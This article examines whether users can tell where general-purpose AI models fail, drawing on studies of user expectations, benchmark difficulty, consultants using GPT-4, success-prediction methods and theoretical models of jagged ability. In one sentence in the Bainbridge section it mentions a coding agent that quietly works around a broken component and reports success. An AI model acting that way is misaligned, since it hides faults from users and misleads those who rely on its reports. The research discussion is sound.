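Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their successes matched people's expectations. A model would score 1 if people were certain it would succeed on every question it got right and expected it to fail on every question it got wrong. They varied how much wrong answers counted. At a threshold of 50%, right and wrong answers have equal weight, and at 99% a wrong answer weighs 99 times as much. The table shows three of the eight models.

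| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and the worst when the penalty was largest. Alpaca, a far weaker model, ranked first at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, because they see a few good answers and expect too much elsewhere.

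The explanation is plausible, but the reversal is slight. Only 0.013 separates the best model from the worst at the 99% threshold, and each score is an estimate from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could easily be due to chance. The beliefs also came from BERT, which imitated how survey participants would judge each model after a single answer. Somebody who had used GPT-4 for a month might have judged it more accurately.

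The same column supports a firmer conclusion, that people's expectations contained very little information about where each model would fail. At a 99% threshold, the score is almost exactly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, which was 38% or 39% for all eight models. On those questions, people had on average given the model a little over a 60% chance of being right, whether it was GPT-4 or Alpaca. Someone who accepts answers only when they put that chance above 80% might still be safe with an average like that.

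### Hard for people, hard for the model

The most natural way to guess where a system's boundary lies is to consider how hard a task is for people. A student who can do long division, for example, can presumably add. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this works for language models by comparing successive models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which a group of scientists developed openly.

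The tasks came from five areas: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and transformations of information, such as putting a list into another format. For each area, the researchers chose a measure of difficulty that matched what people find hard, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They sorted the responses into right, wrong and avoidant, meaning that the model declined or dodged the question.

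The models were less accurate on questions that people find hard, so difficulty was some guide to where they would fail. But they also made mistakes on easy questions. According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's press release on the study, newer models improved mainly on difficult questions, which widened their scope but left the errors on easy questions in place. Yael Moros Daval, one of the researchers, concluded that there is no "safe zone" in which people can trust a model to be right.

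The newer models also avoided fewer questions. They answered more of them correctly, but also gave plausible wrong answers where older models had declined or failed to address the question. For several of the later models, more than 60% of the responses that weren't correct were wrong answers rather than avoided questions. The models also didn't hold back more as questions got harder, as people tend to do.

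The researchers also asked people to check the answers and let them say they weren't sure. Participants marked roughly 10% to 40% of wrong answers as right, depending on the task and its difficulty. They could recognise that a question was hard and still accept a wrong answer to it.

The press release's headline calls the models "increasingly unreliable", which is true only in a particular sense, since the newer ones got more questions right. Whether users were better off depended on how well someone checked the answers. For example, with invented numbers that follow the pattern the study found, an old model might get 40 questions out of 100 right, avoid 40 and get 20 wrong, while a new one gets 65 right, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong.

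| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Points if nobody checks | −40 | −55 |
| Points if a checker passes 40% of wrong answers | 8 | 17 |
| Points if a checker passes 10% of wrong answers | 32 | 53 |

With no checker, the new model is worse at a penalty of 4. With even the poorest checking in that range, it is better, as long as the checker accepts all the right answers and catches both models' mistakes equally often. The second assumption favors the new model, because its fluent wrong answers are probably harder to catch than the old model's clumsy ones. The new model would lose its advantage if checkers missed 40% of the old model's mistakes and more than about 47% of the new model's. The human checker's error rate therefore matters as much as the model's.

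### Consultants inside and outside the boundary

These studies used exam questions and puzzles, and their participants had little at stake. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Ethan Mollick and colleagues studied professionals instead, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). The jagged frontier is their metaphor for what researchers now call jaggedness, where a model does well on some tasks and badly on others that people see as similar.

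The researchers recruited 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's individual contributors, and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants did 18 tasks based on developing a new shoe, which the researchers considered within GPT-4's ability. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

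The other consultants did a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They had to advise a company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong conclusion, and only a careful reading of the interviews led to the right one. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got the answer right, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

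This measures a hidden boundary quite directly. The consultants were capable of getting this task right without help, so GPT-4 could not have lowered anyone's score if they had known to ignore it. The introduction to prompting did not help either. The group that received it did worse (about 60% right) than the group given only the model (about 70%). Like the description of the writing assistant's structure, it taught people how to use a tool but not when to avoid it.

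The result resembles the flight planner's Case 3, where a computer's suggestion led some pilots to a poor route, but the evidence here is much stronger because hundreds of people took part. Both studies are weakened by using a single task to represent everything outside the boundary. The researchers searched for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong and people would get right, so the 19 points don't measure how often consultants would encounter such a task in an ordinary week.

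### What has changed since

Developers have since replaced all of the models in these studies several times. The specific mistakes are the most outdated findings. A model from 2026 that plays unfamiliar games better than most people would probably read the interview notes, and it can run a short program to add up numbers. Each of these tests would need new questions to find today's boundary, so it is hard to compare how visible the boundary was then and is now.

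The change from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly has lasted longer. The press release reports that poor avoidance and errors on easy questions persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out as the study was being completed. GPT-5's tendency to choose a wrong option when no right one was available, described earlier, is consistent with this.

People's habits may change more slowly than models do. In the 2026 bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants watched ten attempts, compared with one in the survey by Vafa and colleagues. This experience moved their estimates in the right direction, but by far too little.

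Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that people bring expectations from ordinary machines, which do the same thing every time, and from human teamwork, and that neither set fits a system that outperforms humans on some tasks and fails on others in ways that are hard to understand. They present a theory without new data, but the theory matches how the survey participants reasoned from easy questions to hard ones, as one would with a colleague. Direct tests are scarce, and *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, notes that few researchers have compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people working with them.

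### Predicting the boundary instead of guessing it

If people are bad at guessing when a model will fail, a calculation might do better. In the work on 18 scales of difficulty described earlier (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou and colleagues built a method for predicting whether a given model will succeed at a given question before anyone asks it. The work was partly a response to the 2024 paper on unreliable models, which several of the same researchers wrote.

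The method first rates the question on several scales. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description and three example questions for every level. For example, a children's puzzle asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without her seeing. It might rate 4 for understanding other people's minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o did the rating. Five people also rated a sample and settled their differences, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

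The method then rates the model by running it on the questions. For each scale, the researchers take the questions on which no other scale has a higher rating and plot the model's success rate against the level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

Comparing a model's ability ratings with a question's demand ratings helps predict whether the model will answer correctly, and why. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. A user who needs 80% success needs questions with demands below the model's abilities, because an ability rating marks the level at which the model gets half the answers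 wrong.

To make sharper predictions, the researchers trained a small program for each model on that model's record of right and wrong answers. The program takes the 18 ratings, along with how hard it would be to guess the answer, and estimates the model's probability of success. Once the ratings existed, training took four seconds on a laptop.

### How well the predictions work

The researchers tested the program on questions it was not trained on. The easiest test held back some questions from every task, a harder one held back whole tasks, and the hardest held back whole benchmarks, so that its kinds of question were unlike those used in training. The table gives the discrimination for two models and the accuracy-weighted average for all 15. The last three rows use the usual payoffs.

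| | GPT-4o | o1 | All 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination on new questions from familiar tasks | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination on new tasks | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination on new benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Questions the model got right | 71.3% | 84.3% | |
| Payoff per question if users accept everything | −0.44 | 0.22 | |
| Payoff if users follow the predictions on new benchmarks | about 0.27 | about 0.35 | |
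| Payoff if users always know when the model is right | 0.71 | 0.84 | |

The estimated gains from following the predictions assume that the program's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, that its probabilities are well calibrated, and that the models are as accurate on new benchmarks as on the whole collection. Under these assumptions, following the predictions makes GPT-4o, which otherwise loses points, worth using. It yields less than half of what perfect foresight would.

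Discrimination on new benchmarks was 0.75, clearly better than the alternatives the researchers tried. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question scored 0.69, and a model's average accuracy does not help rank its answers. Calibration also remained good on new benchmarks, with an average error of 0.04.

Predictions were worse for o1 than for GPT-4o, although o1 was the more accurate model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. Even at level 5, the strongest models still succeeded fairly often, so there were too few failures for the program to learn what caused them. The researchers reasonably expect harder and more varied questions to help, but they would need to keep adding them as models improve.

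*ADeLe*, a summary from Microsoft, whose researchers co-wrote the published paper, gives a more impressive figure of about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 do on new tasks. In the 2025 preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's discrimination on familiar tasks. If the two figures are the same result, "accuracy" is the wrong word, because discrimination doesn't measure the share of predictions that are correct, and the figure for unfamiliar tasks would be 0.85.

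### Could a user apply it?

An individual user could not make these predictions alone, because they need thousands of graded answers from the exact model in use, a rating of each request on all the scales, and a program trained for that model. A company that offers the model could do this and show the probability of success beside each answer, or send a question to another model or a person when the probability is low. An existing smaller set of questions gives nearly the same ability estimates, and six of the scales predict almost as well as all of them, so the expense need not be large.

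Users can apply the scales' written descriptions more easily than the program. They can ask whether a request is unusual or combines many small steps, both of which the scales rate, and be more careful if so. These questions also help because the labels people put on tasks can mislead. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because tests with that label require very different things.

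Nobody could memorise the program's full rule, though, because it combines 19 numbers through a large set of decision trees. It is far from parsimonious in Bansal and colleagues' sense. Users would have to read its output each time, as with the icing aid's confidence display, and would probably learn little from it about where the boundary lies in general.

The method also covers only written questions with gradable answers, because those are all the collection contains. Zhou and colleagues left out images, robots and multi-step work, so the predictions don't extend to an agent that works on a spreadsheet for hours. The rating describes the question rather than the particular answer, so it can't catch an occasional mistake on a question the model usually gets right. The model's own confidence might catch such a mistake, if that confidence is informative. Someone also has to run the questions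 again on each new version of the model before the predictions apply to it.

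## Can breadth make the boundary harder to see?

A model with a wider scope could have a less visible boundary for several reasons. A general-purpose model accepts requests it handles badly, writes fluently when it is wrong, and fails too rarely for users to learn much from its failures. Anyone who predicts its failures from its past answers also has to start again with each new version. Users are not necessarily worse off, because a model that fails less often leaves fewer failures to miss. Whether they are depends a good deal on what they use the model for.

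### A text box accepts anything

Nobody can ask a chess program about a contract, because it accepts only chess moves. The input format of a narrow tool shows users part of its boundary without any effort on their part. A general-purpose model accepts questions about contract law in New York and in Tuvalu through the same text box. Users can't tell from the box that the model may have been trained on far less text about contract law in Tuvalu.

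A narrow tool's input format shows only what kind of job it does, and the tool can still fail without warning within that job. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. According to Communications of the ACM's *Making Automation Work*, some of these systems speed up as the driver leaves a motorway, because there is no longer a car ahead. An empty exit ramp is a valid input for the system, just as the cholera bacterium was for MYCIN. A general-purpose model lacks the markers between jobs that a set of narrow tools has, but those tools also have nothing to mark where they fail within a job.

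A text box also gives users more to learn. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a user who checks answers one at a time, always tests the kind of task they know least about, and assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. After t checked answers, the user's uncertainty about the least familiar kind of task is at most a constant times γ/t, where γ measures the most that t answers could reveal. If reliability varies very smoothly with d features of the task, γ grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1). Ignoring constants, this makes γ/t after 1,000 checked answers about 0.05 with one feature and about 16 with four, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

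Gans calls this a speed limit on learning, but it is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees a minimum pace and allows a faster one. The assembly-line game with Marvin is better evidence that a larger space is harder to learn, since workers earned less when the objects had more features. Neither result isolates the effect of the text box. To do that, researchers could give two groups of users the same model, one through a form with fixed fields and the other through a text box, and compare how often each group wrongly relied on the model.

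### Failures too rare to learn from

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, where operators watch machinery that runs itself and take over when something goes wrong. She cites research on vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic way to hold their attention is to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

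She also argued against graceful degradation in computers. A control system can compensate for a developing fault and keep the readings normal until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". This is compatible with the earlier example of the slope system, whose early errors warned its users, because errors are a warning only if somebody sees them. A coding agent that quietly works around a broken component and reports success hides the fault from its users.

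Rarity by itself makes a pattern of failures slower to learn, but it doesn't increase the number of failures a user sees before learning it. Suppose a user checks every answer and has to see five failures before noticing what they have in common. This takes about 25 answers if the model fails 20% of the time and about 250 if it fails 2% of the time, but the user sees five failures either way.

Falling attention does more damage. If the user's work stays the same, complacency can cancel a moderate improvement in the model, but not a large one. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and its user catches four out of five mistakes, so four errors get through in every 100 answers. If the model improves until it is wrong 5% of the time and the user stops checking, five get through. If the error rate falls below 4%, though, fewer errors get through than before, even if the user never checks.

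In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experimental studies that compared different amounts of automation. They ranked the systems in each study by how much of the job the automation did, from gathering information through analysing it to choosing an action and carrying it out. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means an outcome always improved with more automation and −1 means it always got worse.

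| Outcome | Studies | Average rank correlation with the amount of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action. The correlations were 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown.

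These results fit general-purpose models in one respect, since a model that drafts the letter or writes the code has chosen the action. But the researchers varied how much the automation did, not how rarely it failed, so the results support Bainbridge's worry about dependence better than her worry about rarity. The breakdowns were also complete, so participants could hardly miss them, whereas a wrong paragraph in a contract summary is easy to overlook. Most of the studies used student participants. Jamieson and Skraaning more broadly question whether this kind of data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

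Aviation suggests that automation can do more good than harm even when its remaining failures are hard to catch. The ACM article describes an "automation paradox", in which accidents become less likely as automation improves, but often more severe. It also reports 1.4 crashes per million departures in 1989 and 0.2 fatal accidents per million in 2008. The two figures may not count the same events, and automation was only one of many things that changed, but flying did become safer while pilots were relying on computers. Pilots also practise flying by hand. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, but people who use a chatbot at work seldom get training comparable to a pilot's.

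### Updates move the boundary

An update can break something that users have learned to rely on. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* reports experiments in three high-stakes domains in which existing machine learning methods did not produce updates compatible with users' earlier experience.

Users cannot detect this problem from average accuracy. The cliff system from the earlier example is 98% reliable on difficulty levels 1 to 7 and 5% reliable on levels 8 to 10. Users who know this and rely on it only for levels 1 to 7 earn 0.63 per case. Suppose one update raises level 8 to 98%, while another raises levels 8 and 9 to 98% but drops level 1 to 5%. Both raise average accuracy from 70.1% to 79.4%, but users who continue to rely on levels 1 to 7 still earn 0.63 after the first update and only 0.165 after the second.

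Gans assumes that every update is of the first kind and never makes any task worse, so users can safely keep relying on the model wherever it worked before. The only loss is that users who stopped using it for a task get no new evidence about that task, and may keep avoiding it long after the model has learned to do it. This does much less harm than trusting a model with something it can no longer do.

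The results in *AgentTime* and *When Confidence Fails* suggest that the habits users learn with one model go out of date when the model changes. A user who had learned to subtract 20 points from Claude Opus 4.8's estimates of its own scores would have read Opus 5's estimate of 86% as 66%, and might have discarded a nearly perfect run. A clinic that relied on GPT-4o to object when a question had no correct option would have received fewer objections after switching to GPT-5.

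Updates may also arrive faster than people can learn. One worker needed about 45 rounds to learn Marvin's two-condition rule. At five checked answers a week, that would take nine weeks, roughly the time between GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Breadth makes the new errors that come with an update harder to manage. A hospital with a tool for one job can test each new version on the same few hundred cases before anyone relies on it. A company that updates a general-purpose model changes it for every use at once, including uses the company doesn't know about. The backward-compatibility paper proposes penalising new errors during retraining, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. To do this for a general-purpose model, developers would need to know which of its abilities people depend on.

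### Good prose on every subject

Readers use the quality of writing as a clue to the quality of thought. When a trainee's report contains a misused term or a muddled paragraph, a supervisor reads the rest more carefully. Broad pretraining weakens this clue, because a model trained on good prose about many subjects can write like a specialist even about things it has learned little about.

An invented example shows how much the clue might be worth. Suppose trainees write 100 reports, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Twelve of the wrong reports contain clumsy phrasing, and so do eight of the right ones. The supervisor accepts the 80 clean reports, of which 72 are right, and sends the rest back. Each accepted report scores 1 point if it is right and −4 if it is wrong, so the total is 40. A model that is also right 80% of the time but never writes clumsily scores 0, because the supervisor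 can only accept or reject all of its reports. It would have to be right 88% of the time to match the trainees' score.

Programs produced uniform output before broad pretraining, as MYCIN's cholera advice showed, but people didn't mistake its standard phrases for signs of understanding. Fluent prose is different because people have spent their lives learning to read competence into it.

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring helps explain why readers would fall back on such clues. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check the decision as it happens and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. She was writing about process control, but a manager reading a long analysis of an unfamiliar market is in much the same position.

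The direct evidence is suggestive. People who checked answers in the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues accepted many wrong ones, and tidy code may have misled the AI forecasters in tests by Kaddour and colleagues. Neither study varied how polished an answer was while keeping its content the same, so we cannot separate the effect of fluency from that of plausible reasoning. Gans assumes that a model's wrong answers look plausible.

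### Why a random task tends to fall in a long gap

Gans mainly asks how much users lose by not seeing where a model is unreliable, and how that loss changes as models improve. He represents all tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. At randomly scattered points, the model has the right answer. Everywhere else, it estimates from those answers on either side.

The right answers drift unpredictably along the line, like a random walk, so an estimate becomes less certain further from a known point. Its expected squared error is the distance to the known point on the left times the distance to the one on the right, divided by the length of the gap between them. In a gap 8 units long, this is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2 in the middle and 1 × 7 / 8 = 0.875 one unit from either end. In the middle of a 2-unit gap, it is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5.

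He compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose planks sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. Somebody walking across spends 8 metres of every 10 on a long span, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres, the 5-metre figure would make the bridge look acceptable when it isn't. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A random task is more likely to fall in a long gap because long gaps take up more of the line. When the known points are scattered at random, the average task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

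Adding a pylon in the middle of every span shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average span falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, so the bridge is much safer. But the walker's average is still 1.36 times the engineer's, and four fifths of the walk is on the longer spans. Greater coverage shrinks the gaps without making them more even. Gans uses this to explain how benchmark scores can improve while surprising failures persist.

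Where the new pylons go also matters. Adding one in the middle of the 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the walker's average drops from 6.8 metres to 3.6. Adding it in the middle of the 2-metre span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and the walker's average only drops to 6.6. The engineer's average is 3.3 metres in both cases. On a benchmark with one question per span, the two improvements would score the same, so a developer working to that benchmark would have no reason to look for the long gaps.

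### The cost of not seeing the gaps

Gans gives the user a payoff of 1 − error/q for relying on the model and 0 for doing without it. Here q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, as with film suggestions, and low when they do serious harm, as with drug doses. Coverage, λ, is the number of known points per unit of the line.

The average error inside a gap is one sixth of its length. The average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ, so the average error is 1/(3λ). Someone who relies on the model for everything gets an average payoff of 1 − 1/(3λq) per task. Gans writes R for 3λq, which makes the payoff 1 − 1/R, so relying on the model for everything is worthwhile only when R is above 1. A user who could see the expected error of each task would rely on the model only when that error was below q. The table shows the results of his formulas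 for four values of R, where scope is the share of tasks worth giving to the model.

| R | Scope | Payoff if users rely on it for everything | Payoff if users see which tasks pay | Cost of not seeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | −1 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 62% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

The best argument against worrying about hidden boundaries is that quadrupling coverage from R = 1 almost eliminates the loss from not seeing the boundary, even though the boundary is as hidden as before and the gaps are as uneven. At R = 2, 12% of tasks are still past the boundary, but most only slightly, and the good tasks easily make up for them.

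The first row overstates the loss for a sensible user who couldn't see the gaps, because they would not rely on a model with an average payoff of −1. They would earn 0 without it and miss out on 0.18, so their loss from not seeing the gaps would be 0.18, not 1.18. For such a user, the loss rises from 0.18 to 0.34 as R goes from 0.5 to 1, and then falls. It is largest when the model has just become good enough to use for everything. Gans similarly observes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough.

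A company can also misjudge which row it is in. The benchmark with one question per gap makes R look twice as high as it is for the people doing the work. Managers who believe they are at R = 2, where the loss from not seeing the boundary is 0.05, may have put their staff at R = 1, where the loss is 0.34.

The reassuring rows of the table also assume that people keep doing the same kind of work. R is coverage multiplied by tolerance for error. Suppose coverage quadruples, and users respond by moving from internal memos to contracts, where they can tolerate only a quarter as much error. R and the cost are then unchanged. Payoffs are also measured relative to the value of a good answer, so if a good contract is worth ten times as much as a good memo, the same 0.34 is ten times as much money. People seem likely to behave this way, since a better model encourages more demanding work, but Gans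 takes the stakes as given and doesn't estimate how far they rise.

He does consider users who have a low tolerance for large mistakes. When he adds a penalty that grows with the square of the error, the average penalty is three times as large in use as on the benchmark with one question per gap. These users can then do better with a model that is worse on average but more even, while everyone else prefers the stronger, more jagged one.

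### What Gans's model leaves out

Gans chose a single line of tasks, randomly scattered points and a random walk to make the mathematics tractable, and he doesn't claim that they describe a real system. The exact figures in the table depend on these choices, but the general pattern probably doesn't, since any model that fails less often and less badly will do less harm to users who can't predict its failures.

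The assumption that tasks are spread evenly along the line matters more. People mostly ask about things that people write about, so their requests may be concentrated where the known points are dense. If the walker spent 80% of the time on the 2-metre spans, the average span they stood on would be 3.2 metres, less than the engineer's 5, and the usual effect of the inspection paradox would be reversed, to the user's benefit. This concentration is plausible for everyday requests, as with the popular cipher shift that GPT-4 could decode. It is much less plausible for a specialist who turns to a model because little has been published about the problem.

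In the table, breadth also has no effect on what users can see. Whatever R is, they see either the exact error of each task or nothing. Their attention doesn't fade as failures become rarer, and no update breaks a task that used to work. The model therefore shows how much harm a hidden boundary does but can't show whether breadth hides it. If the other mechanisms are at work, the real harm would probably fall more slowly than the sequence 0.34, 0.05, 0.002.

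### Gaps that more coverage may not fill

In the October 2026 preprint *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos tested whether uneven ability has causes other than missing data. He trained very small neural networks on an artificial game in which he could calculate the right answer for every input. Each board has four weights spread over five slots. The total weight in the first slot makes the board low (12 units or less), neutral (13 to 23) or high (24 or more). A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The next board is most likely to be low when the switch is off and high when it is on, and the network has to predict the probabilities for the next board.

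On typical sequences the networks were almost perfect, with an average error of at most about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that uses only the current board. But Tsiokos also constructed difficult sequences, such as a high board followed by several neutral ones. On the worst of these, the networks misplaced about 25 percentage points of probability, which is as badly as they would have done if they had remembered the switch as on when it was off, or off when it was on.

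Most failures on single boards occurred near the cutoffs between categories. Three networks trained on longer sequences misread 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards. Of these 473 misreadings, 433 were on boards within a unit or so of a cutoff, although such boards make up less than 4% of the total. More training near the cutoffs did not consistently fix the problem.

Other changes did reduce misreadings without changing the training data. Some networks had also learned to work out the slot totals, but the part that made the prediction did not receive them. Connecting the two cut misreadings by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. The input format mattered too. Networks that received the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value misread 0, 0 and 2 boards, while networks that received the same totals as plain numbers misread 317, 121 and 10. Tsiokos concludes that coverage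 alone does not account for these effects. In terms of Gans's bridge analogy, a model can be unreliable even close to points that its training covers.

In another experiment relevant to updates, he began with a component that calculated the totals correctly for all 1,555 short sequences of weights, then continued training on the prediction task alone. After one training step, only 393, 5 and 518 sequences were still correct in the three runs. When he blocked the prediction training from changing the component, all 1,555 stayed correct. Continued training on one goal can therefore destroy an exact ability, which Gans's assumption about updates rules out. Training on both goals together largely protected the ability.

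These networks have about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos ran each condition only three times on one family of tasks, so it is unclear whether large language models behave the same way. His constructed sequences also show where failures can occur but not how often a user would encounter one. If the pattern did carry over, users who knew the cutoffs could learn part of the boundary through a short rule, "be careful near a cutoff." The rest would be harder to learn. Of 42 sequences on which the later networks failed his accuracy check, 20 involved a misread board and 3 a fault in carrying the switch forward. Tsiokos could not find the cause of the other 19, even though he knew the right answer to every one.
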